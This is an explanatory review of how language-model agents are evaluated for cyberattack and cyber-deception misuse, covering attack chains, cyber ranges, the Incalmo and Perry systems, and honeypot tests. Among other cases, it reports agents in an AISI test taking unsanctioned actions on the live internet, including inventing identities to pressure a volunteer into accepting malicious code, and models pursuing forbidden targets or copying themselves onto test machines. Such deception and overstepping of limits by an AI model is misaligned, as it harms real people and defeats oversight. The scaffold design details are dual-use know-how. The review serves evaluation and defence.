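# Evaluating the misuse potential of AI systems for cyberattack and cyber deception

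## What are these systems, and what does "misuse potential" mean?

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and then produce new text, including computer code. Because computer networks run on code, these models can help people break into networks or protect them. Misuse potential is the harm that people could do with such a model. Many evaluators also separately study the harm a model could do through its own unauthorised actions. Evaluating misuse potential means finding out, preferably before release, what a model could contribute to a cyberattack or a deception, and under what conditions.

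### Attackers and decoys

An AI agent is a language model that has tools and works in repeated steps towards a goal. In a cyberattack, the cycle runs roughly as follows. The model reads its goal and the information gathered so far, then chooses an action, such as finding out which machines are on a network. Software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, carries out the action and returns the result. The model uses the result to revise its plan and choose the next action, and the cycle may repeat hundreds of times. The scaffold also supplies the tools, memory and standing instructions, and a model's performance can depend heavily on it.

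Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, compare such agents with older hacking tools. With a conventional tool, people can list in advance everything it might do, the operator chooses the target, and using it well takes training. An agent loosens all three limits: its actions and their effects are hard to predict, and far more people can operate it. The first attempts to build such agents date from 2023. By 2025, research prototypes such as Incalmo could match junior penetration testers, specialists organisations hire to break into their own systems.

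Other systems use language models to mislead intruders. Defenders have long planted decoys, such as fake machines, files or credentials, that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so anyone who does arouses suspicion. A honeypot is a decoy computer or service that attracts attackers so that defenders can detect or study them. An empty machine fools few people for long, and filling one with believable content by hand is slow. A language model can write the fake documents, reply to an intruder roughly as a real machine would, or help decide where to place the decoys. Researchers have built frameworks such as Perry for experiments with deceptive defences. These systems are mostly defensive, but they depend on producing convincing fakes, which a fraudster also needs to do to fool an employee.

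Control over either kind of system depends on who holds the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests and close accounts. An open-weight model's maker can do neither after release, because anyone can download, run and modify the model's parameters (the numbers set during training). AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in 2026 that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. On that estimate, restrictions on the best closed models delay unrestricted access to similar abilities by only a few months.

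### The attack chain

A break-in is a sequence of tasks, and a model may be good at some and poor at others. The usual description of the sequence comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides an attack into seven stages, based on intrusions that the company's response team observed between 2004 and 2010.

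| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attacker chooses a target and gathers information about it |
| Weaponization | The attacker joins an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to software for remote access |
| Delivery | The package reaches the target, for example by email |
| Exploitation | The attacker's code runs, through a software flaw or a deceived user |
| Installation | The attacker secures lasting access to the machine |
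| Command and control | The machine opens a channel through which the attacker can direct it |
| Actions on objectives | The attacker pursues the real aim, such as stealing data or moving to other machines |

The paper uses the word "chain" because a break at any stage stops the whole attack. It argues that even an intruder with a new zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, can still fail by reusing old tools at the other stages, because defenders may recognise those tools. Its matrix of countermeasures ranges from detecting and denying to deceiving, and includes the honeypot as a way to deceive an intruder at the last stage. The paper concludes that attackers have no inherent advantage.

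That conclusion assumes that attackers must reuse tools and infrastructure for an intrusion to pay. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main risk of AI is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to need rare expertise or months of labour. If attackers can cheaply make new tools for every stage, defenders can rely less on seeing the old ones again. The chain still describes an attack well, but the optimistic conclusion drawn from it needs new evidence.

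MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base of adversary behaviour grounded in real-world observations. It provides a vocabulary for what attackers do during the sequence of events in the Lockheed Martin model, sorting behaviour into tactics, the attacker's immediate aims, and techniques, the ways of achieving them. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks. An evaluator can use the list to check which parts of an attack a set of tests covers.

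Counting techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue is a poor way to measure danger, however. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity to ATT&CK. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with Anthropic's own risk score (0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The actor with the highest score, behind an espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. Unlike them, it used a scaffold that let the model link one stage to the next with little human direction, and the catalogue had no entry for that. Anthropic devised the risk score itself and the accounts are a selected group, so the exact correlation deserves little weight. The catalogue did have a gap, though, and MITRE's October release added techniques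 that involve AI.

### How evaluators test

The simplest practical test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that the model solves by finding a hidden string of text. This makes scoring easy, but each puzzle tests only one skill. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where an agent can safely attempt a multi-step attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved from adapting public puzzles to building its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring a real defender would have in place.

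Evaluators also use red teams, which are people or software with permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses. A red team may attack a company's network, perhaps with an AI agent as its tool, or it may attack an AI model itself, trying to get past the safeguards that stop the model from helping criminals. In AI testing, "honeypot" can also mean a temptation planted to test whether a model will break its rules.

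### Five things that people confuse

News reports often conflate five separate things: capability (what the model can do), compliance (what it will do when someone asks), propensity (what it does unasked), uplift (how much better a given person does with it than with the other resources available), and harm (how much damage results). One of these can rise or fall while another stays the same or moves in the opposite direction.

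A model can be more capable of cyberattacks and still less likely to comply with requests for them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra earned a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. On OpenAI's set of attempts to talk a model past its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier, weaker GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other safeguards would still have to catch the remaining 8.5%, as well as repeated attempts by determined attackers.

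Propensity became a prominent concern in July 2026, when AISI was running a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, directed at real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer refused it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The conditions were unusual because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs a faulty task description led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed.

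A single test also can't establish a model's propensity. OpenAI set very hard tasks in a simulated environment and placed tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, pursued them in 56% of tests, while Astra pursued them in none. Weeks later, AISI found that in its own simulations Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models. Both results can be true because a model may misbehave in one situation and not in another.

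Uplift depends on both the model and the person using it. A model that can write an exploit saves some time for an expert who could write one in an afternoon, but it may give a novice an ability they never had. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore distinguish help that lets more people mount sophisticated attacks from help that lets existing attackers work faster and on a larger scale. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the large developers, notes that company rules concentrate on low-skilled users. Skilled and well-funded groups may gain less from a model at first, but they could do the most damage.

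A model can score high on a capability test and still be far from causing harm. For example, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This was a real advance, but with only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

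Someone who wants to use the model against a real company needs access to the model and a way past its safeguards. They also need a way into the company's network, which AISI gave the model at the start of its test. The model must then work while defenders are watching. AISI's range had no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Even when a break-in succeeds, the victim may lose a few hours or a great deal of money, depending on what the intruder finds and how good the backups are.

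Conversely, a model too weak to run an attack can still help an attacker do research, write persuasive emails or fix faulty code. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, solved only 11 of the 50 challenges that Rodriguez and colleagues gave it. The same researchers could draw on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

### Dual use

The useful and dangerous parts of these abilities are largely the same, so nobody can remove one and leave the other intact. A defender must find a flaw to repair it and a criminal must find it to exploit it, so the model's work may be identical up to that point. Even a working exploit has an honest use, which is to prove to a sceptical software maker that a flaw is serious. The purpose of a request is therefore often unclear from its text. Whether it is misuse depends on who is asking, whether they have permission, and what they do next.

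Much also depends on timing. A newly found flaw helps defenders only after someone has written a fix and the affected organisations have installed it, while an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't. Happe and colleagues expect the short-term balance to favour attackers for reasons like this, though they say cheap security testing may in the long run help those who could never afford it. This is a forecast, and the outcome could differ between organisations. A large software company can find and fix flaws in its own code before release, but a small hospital with old equipment cannot.

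Security researchers faced this dilemma before language models existed. Since the 1990s they have argued over whether to publish flaws openly, which forces makers to act, or to tell the maker privately and wait for a fix. Governments have also tried controls. In 2013 the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms and dual-use exports, added intrusion software to their control list. Researchers and software companies protested that the rule would hinder ordinary work, such as sharing flaws across borders. The United States declined to apply the rule as first written, and the members later narrowed it. Biology has a similar debate, but Happe and colleagues point out that a laboratory is expensive to set up, whereas a capable model costs little to start using and almost nothing to use again.

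### Who does the testing

Developers have the fullest access to their own models and the most at stake in the test results. OpenAI set the capability threshold at which Astra would require stronger safeguards, ran the tests, decided that the model had crossed the threshold, and then judged its own safeguards sufficient for release. It also delayed parts of the model's development, which is some evidence that such tests are not only for show. Still, a company benefits when the model it sells is seen as both powerful and safe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that society should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on institutional faith alone, and the same standard should apply to a developer's report on itself.

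AISI has no model to sell. Its interest is national security, and it published an unflattering account of its own July incident. But it relies on developers' cooperation to test models with their filters off, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that the Chinese model trailed the leading closed American ones. The finding may well be right, but the US government also has an industrial interest in hearing it. The US government has been less open about its separate plan for voluntary tests of American models' hacking ability. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported in August that an official gave no immediate details of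 the measures or of how the government would report results.

Outside firms sell specialist skill in testing. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* says OpenAI and Anthropic use its tests, and argues that single tasks miss much of what happens in a real attack. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises elaborate simulated networks and quotes AISI thanking the firm for building some of AISI's ranges. Both firms have a commercial reason to say that testing should become more elaborate, although AISI's own experience with puzzles supports the same conclusion.

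University researchers depend less on the developers' goodwill and can criticise them freely. They usually have to work with models that are already public, so their results tend to come after release. They also advance their careers by publishing methods in full, which is a problem when a method makes it easier to break into computers.

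## How do language models plan a cyberattack in published research systems?

### From adviser to agent

The first research systems relied largely on a person to carry out the attack. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) dates the earliest paper on the subject to July 2023. In that work, ChatGPT drafted attack plans, and a small prototype acted alone, though only against one deliberately vulnerable machine. PentestGPT, which many later studies use as a point of comparison, followed a month later. Its model kept a branching to-do list and proposed the next step, and a human operator carried it out and reported the result. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) points out that the operator could also correct errors in the model's commands, so the operator deserves some of the credit for PentestGPT's early results.

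Two technical changes made the human operator less necessary. In 2024, models became able to call outside software directly. Their context, the amount of text they can consider at once, also grew, typically from 4,000–16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 64,000–128,000. By February 2024, one team had an agent that found flaws in websites without human help, and in early 2025 researchers moved from single machines to whole networks.

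In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) sort published research systems into assistants that advise a person, agents that act alone, and hybrids that split the work among several components. They tested six systems and found that they performed much worse on tasks with many steps. All six failed completely at tasks that required reacting to live network traffic.

Agents have improved quickly. In an earlier study by the research organisation RAND, people with an AI adviser mostly struggled with a set of security puzzles. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same puzzles to agents built on newer models, and the agents solved each one in under an hour. Because the models had also improved, the switch from adviser to agent may explain only part of the difference.

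### How Incalmo divides the work

Attacking a network is harder than attacking one machine, because the valuable data is rarely on the first machine an intruder reaches. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) illustrates this with the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The intruders entered two web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months. On one server they found login details stored as plain text, which they used to reach the databases and copy personal data from 48 of them. Anyone planning such an attack has to notice that something found on one machine is useful on another, perhaps many steps later.

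Earlier systems mostly relied on the language model to decide what to do, write the exact commands, read the raw output and keep all of it in its context. Incalmo, which Singer and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University with Anthropic, uses the language model mainly as a planner. The model chooses among five kinds of high-level task, such as scanning a network or copying data out, which correspond roughly to stages of the attack chain. Separate components then work out the details, carry out the task and report the result. In the standard version, these components are ordinary programs, not language models, and contain knowledge that security experts added in advance.

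Supporting services keep track of what the attack has uncovered so far, so the model doesn't have to keep the whole history in its context. One service holds a structured record of the network that the model can query. Another uses that record to list the routes to a target that look open. A third stays connected to the machines the system already controls.

Singer and colleagues took this division of labour from human red teams, whose members think in stages and rely on established tools for the details. They describe the design as a combination of known good practices. One precedent was a 2024 prototype in which, according to Happe, putting a planner above several specialised agents improved results about sixfold.

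In one run on a copy of the Equifax network, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 acted as the planner. It first took over a web server that did not help it get further. It then chose the other web server, found login details there, and directed the copying of data from all 48 databases. The model made the decision to switch servers, while the programs it directed supplied the technical skill.

### What Incalmo achieved

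To test the system, Singer and colleagues built MHBench, a benchmark of 40 emulated networks in which real operating systems and services run on virtual machines. They designed ten of the networks by hand, modeling some on real breaches, and generated the other thirty with an algorithm that imitates the layout of company networks. Each network has 22 to 50 machines and 2 to 48 critical assets, meaning key machines or sets of data. A full attack takes 5 to 104 tasks. Each system had five attempts at each network, with up to 75 minutes per attempt.

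Incalmo with Sonnet 4 reached a critical asset in 37 of the 40 networks. The best comparison system, which also used Sonnet 4, did so in 3. Incalmo's successful runs took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. The comparison system was a plain scaffold that let the model issue commands directly, with instructions the team wrote with an expert at a leading AI developer. It was the only comparison system the team ran on all 40 networks, because it had done better than PentestGPT and two other published systems on a subset of ten.

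The headline number depends on a generous definition of success. Let *C* be the set of critical assets in a network and *G*ₜ the set that a system obtains in attempt *t*. The network counts as a success if *G*ₜ contains at least one asset in at least one of the five attempts. A stricter measure, total acquisition, is the share of all critical assets that the system obtained at least once:

|*G*₁ ∪ *G*₂ ∪ … ∪ *G*₅| / |*C*|

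Incalmo took all the assets in only 9 networks and at least half of them in 21. The comparison system never took more than 24% of the assets in any network. Incalmo was also fairly consistent, succeeding in all five attempts in 28 networks. It could usually reach something valuable, but it did not usually take over the whole network.

Some of the shortfall came from poor planning. In some runs the model obtained one asset and stopped, although it could have queried the route service for remaining paths. The three networks where Incalmo failed outright can only be solved by surveying them from both inside and outside, but the model planned as if both surveys would show the same thing.

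The tests also left out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Every flaw in MHBench was already public, so the results don't show whether Incalmo could find new ones. The networks, like the AISI range described in the previous section, had no active defenders. Companies rarely disclose how their networks are built, so the team relied on public sources to make its copies realistic. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) credits MHBench with covering attacks across several machines, which common puzzle collections omit, but its own evaluation uses a live company-style network with protective software running.

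Anthropic, summarising an earlier version of the study with ten networks, also disclosed that the team had built some of Incalmo's tools with these particular scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need to add new ones to threaten real networks. The 37 successes therefore reflect the programmers' expertise as well as the model's, since the model could order a break-in and leave a prepared program to perform it. Singer and colleagues still published the code because they believed that such tools tend to help defenders more than attackers.

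### Why the earlier systems failed

Singer and colleagues wrote reference solutions for the ten networks in the subset, then reviewed the logs by hand to find out what had gone wrong in the systems that did everything with one model. They looked most closely at the strongest comparison system, checking whether each task was relevant to the attack and, if so, whether the model had carried it out correctly.

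Depending on the model and the network, 47–90% of the tasks were irrelevant. PentestGPT, for example, often suggested covering its tracks on the attacker's own machine, where this was unnecessary. Of the relevant tasks, the comparison system carried out 6–41% incorrectly. Such errors are serious in a network because, after a failed break-in, every machine behind the target also stays hidden. Even when a break-in succeeded, the system often controlled the captured machine by makeshift means that became less reliable as the chain of machines grew longer.

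Singer and colleagues also think that overloaded context made it hard for the model to keep to a plan. In one run, the system issued 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens of text, including more than 30,000 characters of file locations from a single command. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the other failures, because the researchers inferred the effect from the logs and did not test it separately. Overloaded context also can't explain every case, since PentestGPT never got beyond six commands before giving up and its context had little time to fill.

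### The scaffold against the size of the model

The team then ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to measure how much each one contributes. They used the same ten networks and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's newer reasoning models, including GPT-5, are missing because a safeguard blocked them from carrying out attacks.

| System tested | Networks (of 10) where it reached a critical asset |
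|---|---|
| Larger models in the plain scaffold | 2 |
| Smaller models with Incalmo | 9 |
| Each of the ten models with Incalmo | 6 to 9, depending on the model |
| Incalmo without the model's access to the record and route services | 1 to 5 fewer than with it |
| Incalmo without the high-level tasks | 0, whichever model planned |

In these tests, the scaffold mattered more than model size. Anthropic's small Haiku 3.5 copied data from every database in the Equifax network when it used Incalmo, while the larger Sonnet 4 got only one file in the plain scaffold.

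The high-level tasks made the biggest difference. Without them, the models could still consult the services and choose from 19 smaller ready-made actions, but none could combine those actions into an attack that reached a critical asset in any network.

Singer and colleagues also tested whether a language model, Sonnet 3.5, could replace the ordinary programs that carry out the tasks. The model failed in all three test networks when it took over all five kinds of task. When it took over only one kind and the programs did the rest, it could succeed with some kinds but not others. The researchers allowed it only ten interactions per task to limit costs, which may have held it back. Still, the result suggests that models of that generation could plan an attack but could not yet reliably carry one out.

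A model can therefore look much weaker when tested alone than inside a good scaffold. Someone who tested Sonnet 4 only in the plain scaffold would have seen it succeed in 3 of 40 networks, and might have concluded that it could hardly attack a network at all. Because a test score measures the model and scaffold together, evaluators who want to know what a skilled attacker could achieve have to put real effort into elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can.

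Incalmo contains a lot of expert knowledge, so a model's score with it overstates what a novice could do with the model alone. The score with Incalmo is a better guide than the score without it when the attacker can obtain or build a scaffold that suits the target.

### Does the gap persist with newer models?

Newer models need less help, but the available evidence suggests that a good scaffold still makes a large difference on hard tasks.

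In September 2025, Anthropic took an early measurement of how well its models could attack a set of the Incalmo networks without Incalmo, a specialised scaffold it had dropped because its models had improved. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model, describes the results. Sonnet 4.5 had some success in four networks, but neither it nor any earlier Claude model in the comparison obtained a critical asset in five others. Anthropic called those failures a sign of a critical gap in the model's ability to run attacks mostly by itself. It also expected specialised scaffolds to become less necessary as models improve.

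In a comparison Anthropic published on the Equifax network, Sonnet 3.5 alone never found its targets and gave up, but with Incalmo it took data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without Incalmo, though only in two of five attempts, and in the run Anthropic describes it reached at least two databases. The newer model could recall a well-known flaw and work out how to use it, which Incalmo had previously done for the model. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, took the result as evidence that AI capabilities are advancing quickly. That seems right, although a well-documented flaw from 2017 is about the easiest kind for a model to recall.

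*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five scaffolds using older and newer models. On 104 website challenges, the scaffolds solved between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The researchers conclude that many scaffolds made up for temporary weaknesses in the models, such as short contexts, and lose their value as models improve. But the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank only from 12 percentage points to 9, so the choice of scaffold still mattered.

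On a company-style network of five machines, earlier systems took over two machines at most. Deng and colleagues built a scaffold that estimates how difficult a path will be before committing to it. When they paired it with frontier models, it took over four. They were testing their own system, so independent replication would be useful, but their analysis of failures makes the result plausible. In 200 failed runs of the earlier systems, 42% of failures came from missing tools or knowledge, which engineers can supply. The other 58% came from poor planning or from losing track of earlier findings. On the five-machine network, these problems caused 79% of failures.

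Specialised scaffolds can also reduce performance. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 13 openly available attack frameworks with two general coding agents, which had only simple instructions, on the same website challenges. The coding agents scored 72 and 69, ahead of most of the specialised systems. Single-agent designs often matched those that divided the work among several agents. Some frameworks improved when the researchers removed their built-in reference material, in one case from 42 to 57, because it had steered the model towards the wrong kind of attack.

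This is less of a contradiction than it looks. The general coding agents were mature commercial products, so their models already had well-developed scaffolds. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) similarly reports that general-purpose scaffolds were enough for models to break into test machines and copy themselves there. The basic scaffold that anyone can obtain has become much better, so a specialised one adds less, at least on tasks that involve a single website or machine. Peng and colleagues did not test networks, where Incalmo had shown its advantage.

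Evidence from outside security also gives little reason to expect the gap to close by itself. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that changing the scaffold could shift a single model's accuracy on general assistant tasks by as much as 28 percentage points. On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

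Agents in a plain scaffold still have difficulty coordinating across several machines. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested five agents on 65 tasks that required lasting access to more than one machine. Two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-pro, each installed something on at least one machine in about two thirds of the tasks, but this did not always give them lasting access to every machine the task required. All five agents used the same scaffold, so the test can't show how much a better one would have helped.

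In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) compare the old version of PentestGPT with its autonomous successor. They ran the old version on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, with a person typing in its commands. They ran the successor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, after obtaining approved access because the company's restrictions had interrupted some early runs. The successor divides the work much as Incalmo does. One model role plans, another carries out tasks, and an ordinary program checks the evidence and keeps the record. The successor solved all three test machines every time, while the old version solved one and completed about half of the steps on the other two.

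The model and scaffold changed together, so this comparison can't show which one caused the improvement. All three machines also have published solutions that the models may have seen in training. The researchers' tests of what still limits such agents are more informative. They gave both versions an extra memory of earlier findings, and neither did better. On the simple machines, though, the newer agent had not been losing track of anything, so there was no forgetting for the memory to correct.

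They then tried a harder machine, with the newer Claude Opus 5 and without the extra memory. All three runs used all 60 allowed decisions without breaking in. The agent kept dividing its survey of the machine into smaller and smaller pieces, and in two of the runs the final record contained no attempt to break in. The agent had not repeated forgotten work, so forgetting was probably not the problem. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that overloaded context, one of Singer and colleagues' explanations, matters less for newer agents than failure to commit to a promising path.

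A better scaffold might help an agent commit, but at some stages the model itself seems to set the limit. *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) compared several designs on simulated networks, including agents that learn an attack by trial and error instead of using a language model. On a network of 1,010 machines, the trial-and-error agent gained full control of a machine in at most 3.5% of runs, while two language models did so in 44.5% and 91.0%. On a smaller, closely monitored network, the trial-and-error agent did better, because the language models rarely turned control of a machine into disruption. The study attributes success at that last stage more to the model's capability than to the architecture around it. An evaluator who tests one scaffold on one network could therefore badly underrate a model, or blame the scaffold for the model's weakness.

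## How are language models used in cyber deception, and does deception stop AI attackers?

### What decoys are for

An AI agent attacking a network chooses each step based on what the target's computers send back. Defenders control those computers, so they can make them send back false information. Defenders have used this tactic against human intruders since the 1980s or earlier, according to *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots that use language models.

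Defenders use decoys mainly to detect, delay and distract intruders. Only an intruder should touch a decoy, so contact with one is a much clearer warning than most entries in a company's ordinary logs, where a few hostile actions are mixed in with a huge number of innocent ones. Decoys can waste an intruder's time, and an intruder who settles for a fake database may never look for the real one. Defenders also watch intruders inside honeypots to learn new methods of attack.

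For decades, defenders using honeypots had to choose between realism and safety. A low-interaction honeypot returns a limited set of prepared replies. It is cheap and gives an intruder almost nothing to take over, but it is unlikely to fool a skilled person for long. A high-interaction honeypot, generally a real computer, is far more convincing but costs more to run, and an intruder who captures it may be able to use it to attack other machines.

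### What language models add

Language models seemed to make decoys both realistic and safe. A model can make up a simulated computer's replies to an intruder's commands, so the intruder has no real computer to take over.

The simplest use of language models in cyber deception is to write bait in advance. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (2024) tested whether they could produce decoy files and honeywords, which are fake passwords stored beside real ones so that a thief who tries them sets off an alarm. It concluded that they could, based on its own quality measures. A model can also help plan a deception. In Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues' *SPADE* (2025), a model receives an analysis of a piece of malware and proposes ways to mislead it, and an engineer chooses among the proposals. The researchers scored these plans by comparing their text with reference answers and by asking experts, so the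 scores don't show whether the plans would fool live malware.

Running a honeypot live is harder, because the model has to answer whatever the intruder types. The first working system passed each command to GPT-3.5, together with all the earlier ones, and returned the model's reply as if it came from a Linux machine. In one test, 12 experts often could not identify the simulated replies. In a stricter study, five computer science graduate students judged more than 1,400 of GPT-3.5's replies and found only 52% convincing. Later designs use the model less. A filter turns away routine traffic, an ordinary program answers commands that have fixed replies, and the model handles the rest. Another component records what the intruder has changed.

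Bridges and colleagues found only modest gains when researchers put honeypots that use language models on the open internet. In a three-week deployment by Guan and colleagues (2024), 99.2% of all activity was simple scripted scanning. Among the remaining sessions, the average length rose from 2.96 commands with a conventional honeypot to 5.83 with the best language model, an increase that may not justify the cost of the model. In two other large honeypot datasets, fewer than 1% of connections led to a real attack session after login.

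The survey calls this shortage of interesting traffic a "data desert". The shortage makes results hard to interpret, because a short session could mean that the attacker saw through the honeypot or that a simple script had finished. Bridges and colleagues conclude that language-model honeypots are too expensive to use against scripted attacks and still not convincing enough to fool skilled people. They argue that the honeypots should instead target AI agents, which are flexible enough to follow a false lead and have to rely on what they read. This was largely conjecture in 2025, but researchers can test it in a laboratory by setting agents against decoys.

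### Perry's simulated networks

A company that wants to know whether decoys would help could plant fake files or fake machines, spread them evenly or cluster them around its most valuable data, and respond to an alarm in different ways. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for trying out such choices. The framework separates what a strategy should do from the commands that carry it out, as does Incalmo, an project Singer also led.

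A Perry scenario consists of a network, an attacker and a defence. The user writes the defence as a few high-level rules. One rule might place decoy machines on an important part of the network, and another might restore a machine to a clean state if it contacts a decoy. Perry translates these actions into commands for an emulated network of the kind used to test Incalmo. It also translates raw logs into simple events that the rules can respond to, such as a machine using a fake credential. Because the rules don't refer to particular machines, the same strategy can run in a different network without changes. One defence that took 467 lines of code with existing tools took 44 with Perry.

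The researchers ran 55 scenarios using five scripted attackers, four basic deception strategies and five networks of 20 to 50 machines. One network imitated Equifax's, and another was inspired by the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They repeated most experiments five times and averaged the results.

The same strategy worked much better against some attackers than others. A layered defence of honeypots, fake data and fake credentials leading to the honeypots delayed an imitation of the Equifax intruders by 49%. It delayed another attacker by only about 3%, because that attacker already knew the network's layout, went straight to the valuable machines and touched the decoys only after copying all the data. In the pipeline network, giving this well-informed attacker a false picture of the layout slowed it by about 55%. Concentrating the decoys around the critical equipment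 slowed it much more, but let it reach less important machines.

Decoys that nobody monitored mostly just delayed attackers. The scripted attackers were fast enough to explore every route, real and fake, and usually still reached their goals. The defences that stopped attacks reacted when someone touched a decoy. In the Equifax network, an attacker that searched methodically achieved 86% of its goals against the layered defence. Adding detailed monitoring of each machine, so that the defence noticed more contact with decoys, reduced this to 3%. In the pipeline network, the same addition only reduced it from 100% to 60%.

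### Perry against an AI attacker

All of those attackers were ordinary programs following a plan. In one more experiment, Singer and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the attacker, which wrote its own commands and read the results. They ran it ten times without decoys and ten times against each of three deception strategies.

| Defence | Runs (of 10) in which the model stole data | Share of commands spent on decoys |
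|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 2 | 0% |
| Static decoys | 0 | 92% |
| Layered decoys | 0 | 90% |
| Decoys that trigger a response | 0 | 88% |

The fall from two thefts to none looks like protection, but it could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows why. Compare the ten runs without decoys with the ten under any one strategy, and suppose that decoys made no difference. Two of the 20 runs succeeded. The probability that both would happen to fall in the group without decoys is

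C(10, 2) / C(20, 2) = 45 / 190 ≈ 0.24,

where C(*n*, 2) is the number of ways to choose two runs from *n*. The opposite result, with both thefts in the group with decoys, would be equally likely, so the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.47. Treating the three strategies as one group of 30 runs lowers it to about 0.06, which is suggestive but still weak, and the strategies were not the same.

The stronger finding is that the model spent about nine tenths of its commands on decoys under every strategy, and two more or two fewer successes would not change that. The model did not simply ignore the decoys or quickly see through them. This does not show whether a better attacker would have stolen the data anyway, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in eight of ten runs even without decoys, and it worked in a plain scaffold, the kind in which models did badly before Incalmo. Singer and colleagues call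 this an early result and present their findings as illustrations of what Perry can do.

### Honeyval and the need for control tests

When an AI agent attacks a honeypot and gives up after a few minutes, it may have recognised the honeypot, or it may be a poor hacker that would have given up on a real system too. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck et al., 2026) presents a test that can tell these cases apart. The researchers were from ETH Zurich, Google, Google DeepMind and other institutions.

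Honeyval uses 16 small web applications of the kind that pass data between services. Each has a written specification and one goal for the attacker, such as deleting a table from its database. In the main task, a language model acts as a honeypot by imitating the application, and an AI agent tries to reach the goal. The agent can't succeed because there is no real application. In a separate control task, the agent attacks real versions of the applications, some secure and some vulnerable, to measure its skill and how often it mistakes a real system for a honeypot. In another, the honeypot has to answer ordinary requests correctly.

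The researchers tested five inexpensive models as honeypots against four agents. On average, an agent sent 78.5 requests to a language-model honeypot before stopping, compared with 30.7 to a simple honeypot with prepared replies. The agents were capable attackers, breaking into 59% to 99% of the vulnerable real applications in the standard set-up. They were told that they might meet a honeypot, and they could report one. They recognised the simple honeypots most of the time but the language-model ones only 24% of the time on average. One agent, Gemini CLI, reported many of the language-model honeypots, but its reports were of little use because it raised false alarms about real applications at a similar rate.

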